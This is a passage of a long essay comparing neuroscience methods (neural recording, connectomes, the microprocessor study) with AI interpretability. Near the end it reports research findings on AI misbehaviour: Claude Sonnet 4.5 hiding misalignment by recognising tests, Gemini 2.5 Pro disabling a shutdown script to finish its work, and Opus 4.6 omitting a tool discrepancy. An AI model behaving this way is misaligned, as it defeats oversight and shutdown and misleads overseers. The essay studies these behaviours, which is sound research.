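A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which an electrode close to the neuron can time to within a millisecond. Neuropixels probes are thin silicon needles with 960 recording sites, of which researchers can use 384 at once. Software groups the spikes by neuron by comparing their shapes and their strength at neighbouring sites. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), experiments with several probes record hundreds to a few thousand neurons. The probes miss every neuron that isn't close to one of them.

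Calcium imaging records many more neurons but measures the timing of their spikes less precisely. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically modify an animal to produce GCaMP, a protein that fluoresces when it binds calcium. They film the brain through a microscope and measure each cell's brightness. With one version of the protein, brightness takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and 150 milliseconds to fall by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

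Brain tissue also scatters light. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less. A GCaMP molecule must absorb two of these photons almost simultaneously to fluoresce, and this rarely happens outside the beam's focus, so the surrounding tissue stays dark. These microscopes can image up to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of its brain. Three-photon microscopes reach about 1.3 millimetres, but most of the brain lies deeper.

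Zanichelli and colleagues' figures show how much the coverage varies between species:

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Measurements per second | Share of the animal's neurons | Share of a human brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 150 | 1.7 | 50% | 1 in 570 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 | 80% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | 2 | 1.4% | 1 in 86,000 |
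| Human | 86 billion | 100 | Over 10,000 | 1 in 860 million | 1 in 860 million |

Zebrafish larvae are good subjects for brain recording because they are transparent. For ZAPBench, a public dataset, researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They held its head still, since larvae swim in bursts that are hard for a microscope to follow.

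Counting neurons alone overstates how much these recordings capture, because a neuron can fire many times between two images. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by the number of times each is measured per second, capped at 200. The mouse recording provides 2 million measurements per second. Recording all 70 million neurons at the full rate would provide 14 billion, so the experiment captured about 0.014% of the possible measurements while covering 1.4% of the neurons.

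Voltage imaging is faster because it uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's electrical state. Researchers have used it to record at least 25,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish over 200 times a second. This captured about a quarter of the possible measurements, compared with 0.4% for the recording of 80,000 neurons once a second. However, the voltage data came from a single fish, and the bright light the method needs usually limits sessions to minutes.

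Flies are harder to film because air-filled breathing tubes run through their brains and distort the light. One team removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each measurement covered a depth of about 10 micrometres, while most cell bodies in the central brain are only 2 to 6 micrometres across. So although the fly has the best wiring maps of any animal, no one has yet recorded its whole brain at the level of single cells.

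In people, ethical limits rule out the genetic changes that calcium imaging requires. Most recordings of individual human neurons therefore take place during brain surgery or in clinical trials of implants. In one study, eight patients agreed to have a Neuropixels probe in their brains for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. The researchers identified 596 neurons in total and up to about 100 at once. Neuralink's implant stays in place for much longer and has 1,024 electrodes. Even if each electrode picked up a different neuron, the implant would record only one in 84 million of the brain's neurons.

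### Mapping the connections

To map a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals and stain it with heavy metals that make the cell membranes visible. A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. Researchers use electron microscopes because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve details much smaller than 250 nanometres.

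Software then aligns the photographs and follows each neuron's outline from slice to slice. It sometimes loses track of a fibre or merges two neurons into one, so people have to proofread the result. Even rare mistakes matter because the fibres are long. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, a one-millimetre axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 slices. If the software made one mistake per 10,000 slices, it would make five on average and have less than a 1% chance of tracing the whole axon correctly.

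In 1986, researchers published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*. According to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, the work took 16 years. The team traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs and combined images from several worms.

Even with automated tracing, fly researchers in a 2018 trial needed an average of 11.2 hours of work per neuron. Better software reduced this to about half an hour for the 2024 map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). Proofreading the map took 33 person-years.

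Two larger fly maps followed in 2026. Both include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow pathways between the brain and the neurons that control the body. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that *Nature* published a female fly's map, with around 160,000 neurons, on 8 June. *Cell* published a male fly's map in September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that the male map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

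Fly researchers now have something like the shared specimen that Olah valued in InceptionV1. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025) sorts the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types. Researchers can often find the same type in another fly and use genetic tools to switch those cells on or off. Two laboratories can therefore study matching neurons, whereas two users of InceptionV1 can study exactly the same ones.

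In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces of the brain. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The team first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that volume, in 14 sessions over six days, and then sliced the same tissue. So for many of these neurons, researchers can look up both what made them respond and which other neurons they connected to. The volume contains 523 million synapses, but people had proofread only about 1,700 axons by January 2025.

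| Map | Neurons | Part of the animal's brain | Share of a human brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | Whole nervous system | 1 in 285 million |
| Female fly, 2024 | 140,000 | Whole brain | 1 in 610,000 |
| Male fly, 2026 | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1 in 520,000 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 120,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 720,000 |
| Human cortex, 2024 | 16,000 | 0.00007% | 1 in 5.4 million |

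The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. When the team released its map, people had fully proofread 104 of the neurons.

### The cost of a whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, an image of it would have 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At two bytes per voxel, the image would take up an exabyte, or a million terabytes. An electron microscope with 91 beams can average up to 200 million voxels per second, so 20 of them would take about four years to image the whole brain.

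Proofreading would cost much more than imaging. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimated that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the same study estimated costs of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

Newer tools could reduce this sharply. Asimov Press reports that Google's PATHFINDER, an AI program for tracing neurons, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If each hour of proofreading takes an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would need 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. At the labour costs in the Wellcome estimate, that would cost roughly $260–780 million. This assumes the program works as well in the rest of the brain as in the tissue its developers tested.

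Other researchers are trying to avoid the most difficult tracing. Expansion microscopy embeds the tissue in a gel that swells until details are large enough for a light microscope. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit, combines this with protein "barcodes". Each neuron produces its own combination of up to 18 proteins, so software can recognise two pieces of the same cell even if it has lost track of the fibre between them. E11 Bio expects its method to make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper, but has demonstrated it on only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

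*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost per neuron at about $16,000 for the worm and projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. A mouse brain would cost $7 billion at $100 per neuron and $70 million at $1. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish, so these estimates, especially the lower one, may be too optimistic.

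Money and politics could delay a map of the whole mouse brain as much as technology could. When the MICrONS results came out in 2025, Forrest Collman, one of the project's scientists, told CNN in a story carried by KION that such a map was not yet feasible but might be in three or four years. The US National Institutes of Health had started a $150 million programme to test whether the methods could scale up. The New York Times (2025) reported that the wider initiative behind the programme had lost 40% of its funding in 2024 and another 20% in March 2025, about half in total. One of the programme's projects aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus, about 2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that this project seemed to be continuing without the government's money.

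### What the maps leave out

Researchers have partly filled one of the gaps that Olah pointed out in connectomes. Software can now predict which chemical a fly neuron releases, and the chemical usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Connectomes still lack connection strengths. Researchers often estimate strength from the number of synapses between two neurons, but synapses that look alike can differ in their effects.

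Electron microscopy also reveals little about chemical signalling. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread beyond a synapse and influence cells not directly connected to the neuron that released them. Researchers have identified 461 pairings of a worm neuropeptide with a receptor it activates. To watch these signals in a living brain, they need a separate fluorescent sensor for each molecule, and they have working sensors for only 12 to 15 neuropeptides and related chemicals. Many maps also miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links, about two nanometres wide, between neurons.

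Mapping destroys the brain, so each map shows one animal at one moment. Synapses change as an animal learns, but researchers can't map the same animal again to see what changed. Comparing maps of different animals is an imperfect substitute, because 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex.

Researchers can film a mouse's brain repeatedly for at least 11 weeks by replacing part of its skull with glass. They can also switch neurons on or off with optogenetics, and the most precise systems can target single cells near the brain's surface. But nobody can return a brain to an earlier state, as activation patching would require. In living people, researchers cannot use optogenetics to control individual neurons.

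### Whether wiring predicts activity

If researchers could calculate a brain's activity from its connectome, the missing measurements would matter less. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that tested this directly in the worm. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and filmed how others responded. They measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs if each direction counts separately. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of chemicals that travelled outside the synapses.

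Results from the fly are more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated over 127,000 neurons from the female fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge and fires when the charge passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is

*w* = *s* × *n* × *W*

where *s* is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, *n* is the number of synapses, and *W* is the same for the whole brain. A connection with 20 synapses is therefore four times as strong as one with five. The researchers adjusted only *W*, choosing a value at which strong activation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

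The model's predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons. For instance, it correctly predicted that a little-known group of taste neurons would suppress feeding. The comparisons mainly concerned feeding and grooming, where signals follow fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. The model leaves out gap junctions and most chemical signalling, and its neurons stay silent until they receive an input, unlike those of a real fly. The worm experiment suggests that these omissions would matter more in other circuits.

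Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with a guess about its purpose. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons, gave all neurons of one type the same adjustable properties, and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Although the training used no recordings from flies, the simulated neurons developed known properties of real ones, such as a preference for movement in a particular direction. This result depended heavily on the correct wiring, so the map contained information about function that the task alone did not provide.

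A map of one animal's brain can also help predict neural activity in others. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) modelled about 3,000 neurons that help a zebrafish larva hold its eyes steady. The wiring came from a single fish, but the model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 others.

Recordings cannot fully replace the missing connection strengths, because many combinations of strengths can produce the same activity. An API customer likewise cannot distinguish two networks that give identical answers. Neuroscientists can determine the strengths by stimulating one neuron and measuring the effect on another. The fly's brain has almost 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, of which about 0.01% share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose testing only the connected pairs, which would still require about 2 million measurements.

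ZAPBench could provide a stricter test. Researchers are mapping the wiring of the same fish whose activity they recorded, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map to be finished within about a year. Modellers could then check whether adding the wiring improves their forecasts of that fish's activity. Forecasts based only on past activity are fairly good one second ahead but worsen over longer periods.

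### Data that anyone can download

Neuroscientists have made their most important maps public. The fly connectomes are free to use online, and Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain* reports that the 1.6-petabyte MICrONS dataset is available through a website called MICrONS Explorer. A student outside these projects can look up every neuron that sends signals to a chosen cell in the fly's brain, but has no such access to the connections in Claude's middle layers.

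Public recordings are also plentiful. A 2024 survey quoted by Zanichelli and colleagues found about 100,000 hours of neural data in open archives. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* reports that the Cosyne 2026 conference included a tutorial on such archives. One archive, from the International Brain Laboratory, contains brain recordings and videos of mice doing the same task in laboratories around the world. By 2025, the project had data from 115 mice and 267 brain areas.

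However, experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that they thought less than 5% of all existing recordings were public. Someone who downloads a connectome also can't run new experiments on the animal, because it is dead. To test a hypothesis about the fly, the student would need living flies and a laboratory, whereas a customer with a question about Claude's behaviour can send it a thousand prompts in an afternoon.

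### The distance to a human brain

Defenders of premise 4 can point out that only tiny brains have been completely mapped. The human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses, over 160 times the number of weights in Kimi K2. Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds, and the images would fill at least 2,000 exabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that, at the 2024 human sample's rate of 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading the map would take 300 billion hours, which is 150 million years of full-time work.

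AI could enormously reduce the proofreading needed for mapping, since software already does most of the tracing, and preserved tissue lasts as long as the imaging takes. Recording has no similar solution, because researchers have to reach neurons deep inside a living person without damaging the surrounding tissue, and both light and electrodes are poorly suited to that. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

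The size of the human brain matters less if researchers want to develop methods rather than explain people. Experiments on flies and fish can test whether a technique recovers a circuit's function, and AI researchers could adopt it without waiting for a human connectome. But small animals also provide the clearest support for premise 4. Forty years after the first map of the worm's 302 neurons, researchers can record only about half of them at once and still don't know how strong most of the connections are.

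## Whether full observation gives understanding

Premise 5 of the observability argument is that recording a network's weights and activations yields an understanding that behavioural and neuroscience-style methods do not. But complete measurements may not explain what researchers want to know, even if they have full access and a large budget.

### Recording, predicting, controlling and explaining

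A box has three switches, A, B and C, and a lamp. Inside, one part compares A with B and sends a signal if they differ. Another part compares that signal with C and lights the lamp if they differ.

An investigator can record the box by logging the voltage on every wire while someone flips the switches, but the log covers only the settings that person tried. With a table of the lamp's state at all eight settings, the investigator can predict the lamp without opening the box. The investigator can control the lamp by connecting it directly to the battery, which keeps it on whatever the switch settings. To explain the lamp's behavior, the investigator would have to show that the two comparisons together light it whenever an odd number of switches is on.

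The explanation also covers cases the table leaves out. If the wire between the two parts breaks, for example, the lamp will follow switch C. For a box with 20 switches built in the same way, the table would need 1,048,576 rows, but the explanation would be hardly any longer.

Anyone with a network's weights can run it to record its activations and predict its response to a given prompt. They can also control it to some extent by steering. But a researcher can do all of this without knowing why the model responds as it does, or how it will respond to kinds of prompts that nobody has run.

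### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that could run video games. The simulator shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

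Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would reveal this hierarchy.

They treated starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours, and counted a transistor switching on as a neuron's spike. They then compared the results of standard analyses with the known design:

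| Analysis | Result | Why it missed the design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types, such as ones that store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing each transistor in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game and 385 stopped one or two | Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that are not specific to a game |
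| Relating transistors' activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in brains | The same pattern can arise from very simple interactions |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
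| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator | It also missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six underlying signals | Signals matching the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

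Many of Jonas and Kording's results from analysing a microprocessor would look like discoveries if they came from a brain. For example, a researcher who removed transistors and observed the effects might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The wiring diagram was more useful because it made an accurate simulator possible. With the simulator, Jonas and Kording could predict the chip's behaviour and change any part of it, but their analyses still did not explain how it computes.

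### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors. Brains do far more in parallel, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a small team of engineers. They advise caution about generalising from one to the other. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has few modules and no randomness, so they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

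A language model also differs from the chip in that its knowledge is in its weights. The chip runs whatever program is in its memory, so the rules of Donkey Kong are not in its transistors. Looking for components specific to Texas in a language model therefore makes more sense than looking for components specific to Donkey Kong in the chip.

The experiments also made little use of the simulator's flexibility. The chip only started up each game, so it never used many of its functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers could write a program that does this, run it twice with one number changed, and copy the state of selected wires from one run to the other. This form of activation patching would probably find an adder much more easily than the analyses in the table. The study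 is strong evidence that more data would not fix those analyses, but it provides less evidence about methods that use full control of the chip.

### Networks without a short explanation

Better experiments may not be enough to understand a system that has no short explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that programmers can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

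Lillicrap and Kording argue that a meaningful understanding requires a compact description. A good description would let programmers write a capable network directly, without training it. They use games to show why this may be impossible for some tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly compact way to evaluate positions in Go. People can write down useful rules, but the rules left out of any short list still make a large difference.

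Recognising objects may be more like playing Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and much else that no general principle would predict. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers cannot readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed networks are not readable.

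Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain performing complicated tasks can be summarised the way physicists summarise a gas, using its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, but each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how brains and networks learn, because learning rules and architectures are much easier to describe than what a system has learned.

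This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of everything a model knows, but it is less convincing for individual behaviours. A model might store a million unrelated facts but retrieve them all by the same method, which could have a short explanation even if the facts do not. Nanda's modular-addition network, which uses Fourier transforms, shows that researchers can sometimes find compact algorithms in trained weights.

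Studying only the learning process would also not be enough for alignment, because the same training code can produce a safe model from one dataset and a model with a backdoor from another.

### What circuit tracing explains

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had full access to a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they tried to explain its answers by tracing its circuits with attribution graphs built from 30 million features. The graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Even in these cases, the explanations covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

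In one successful case, the model supplied "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the model's activations. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

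Removing a transistor from the chip showed only whether a game depended on it, whereas swapping Texas for California tested a prediction about which answer the model would give. A behavioural experiment could have shown that the model gets such questions right, but it could not easily have shown whether the model identifies the state as a step towards the answer. This case supports premise 5.

The one-in-four figure is a rough estimate of the researchers' satisfaction, so it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. They also caution that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and a method would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 7.7%.

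### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* expresses disappointment with the progress of such work, both by the team and by others. It reports that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which often involve large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and agents.

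The team argues that complete reverse engineering still seems far off. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave significant errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks can also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Agents are more complex still because they use tools and act over many turns.

The team now judges methods by how well they perform on specific tasks, and tries the simplest ones first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic subtracted a steering direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method. Nanda (2025) used the same example in a talk about the change,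 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Anthropic achieved this control with a very incomplete explanation of how the model recognised tests. But a fuller explanation would have made it easier to rule out side effects of the steering, which Google DeepMind also considers hard to check.

In another investigation, researchers working for Gemini 2.5 Pro's developer found the cause of a behaviour by changing the model's instructions and observing its response, without needing its internals. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was unsure which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

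*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach favours methods that change a model's behaviour over those that explain it. This could happen if researchers reward only immediate usefulness. But Google DeepMind's tasks can test understanding too, such as when researchers have to discover a hidden goal or predict the effect of an intervention. Its team also accepts that complete reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment.

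### Explanations from natural-language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, produced some of the strongest results of 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

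This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint and misleading clues. The researchers suspected the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They found such examples in the training data. The descriptions helped them find a cause they could confirm without the autoencoder.

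In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Someone who saw only the transcript might have guessed this but could not have confirmed it.

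The method was less successful in Anthropic's auditing test, where auditors with the autoencoders usually failed to find the model's hidden motivation. The autoencoders also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found. They mainly helped the auditors connect the habits to a common cause, which is closer to explaining the model's behavior than finding another habit would be.

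### Using a theory from neuroscience

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), took its ideas from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious, in the sense of being available for speech and reasoning, when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

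The researchers looked for something similar in language models, without taking a position on whether models have experiences. They started with the theory's claim that people can report what is in the workspace, and searched for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to a hidden state *h* would affect the final hidden states at the same and later positions in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gave a matrix *J*, which they used to score every token in the vocabulary:

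scores = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual normalisation step. The highest-scoring words are those that the hidden state would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts, though the model may never say them in the current one. For example, when asked to calculate 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the model had representations of 9 and then 7.

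Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory's account of the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues report that the workspace-like representations make up less than 10% of the variance in any layer, with about 25 concepts active at once.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the workspace's representation of Spanish with one of French. The model then identified the passage as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the old currency. But when it simply continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The theory predicts this kind of difference between flexible reasoning and routine processing.

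The result also shows why the share of variance a method captures is a poor measure of understanding. Natural-language autoencoders capture far more variance than the workspace does, but their descriptions include false details. By contrast, changing one concept in the workspace had specific effects that the researchers could explain.

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but they describe important differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through signals that loop between regions, and transformers largely lack such loops. The theory also predicts specialised neurons with long connections, while the model's workspace shares its neurons with other processing. Anthropic invited the commentary, which is a reason for some caution, but Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

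Anthropic's researchers already had access to every activation in Claude, but they used global workspace theory to decide which properties to look for and which experiments to try. Dehaene and Naccache also influenced the work before publication by asking whether concepts enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as they seem to in people. Later analyses found that when the evidence was ambiguous, the model's later layers quickly settled on one interpretation.

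### Marr's levels

He and colleagues make a broader case for borrowing concepts from the brain sciences. They recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's framework, which explains a system at three levels. A cash register's computational level is the problem it solves, addition. Its algorithmic level is the method, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying the tens. Its implementation level is the machinery, which could be gears or silicon.

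Complete measurements of a network mostly describe its implementation. To explain deception, researchers also have to work at the computational level, where they decide what counts as lying for an AI system and find out when the model does it. At the algorithmic level, they can ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an answer. They can then look for the components responsible. Zhonghao He and colleagues argue that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and given too little attention to the computational level.

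The same gap appears when researchers label examples for a deception probe. Recording more activations will not settle whether a misleading but literally true answer counts as deceptive. Behavioural experiments can help by showing which changes in a situation make the model mislead people. Marr's framework doesn't supply the answers, and He and colleagues offer it mainly as a way to organise research and choose questions.

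A sceptic could argue that interpretability researchers have already absorbed the useful ideas from neuroscience. Ablation resembles a lesion study, steering resembles stimulating neurons, and feature labels resemble descriptions of what makes a neuron respond. Researchers can do all three more precisely in artificial networks, so they may have little to gain from copying techniques designed for sparse and noisy recordings. The microprocessor study supports this view, since several standard neuroscience analyses gave misleading results even with perfect data.

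The sceptic's argument is weaker for theories and experimental designs. Global workspace theory dates from the 1980s, but it led to new experiments on Claude in 2026. AI researchers could have found the idea in the published literature without working with neuroscientists, though Dehaene and Naccache's questions suggest that collaboration helps. This one success shows that AI researchers had not yet absorbed every useful idea from neuroscience, though it doesn't show that other theories of the brain will be equally useful.
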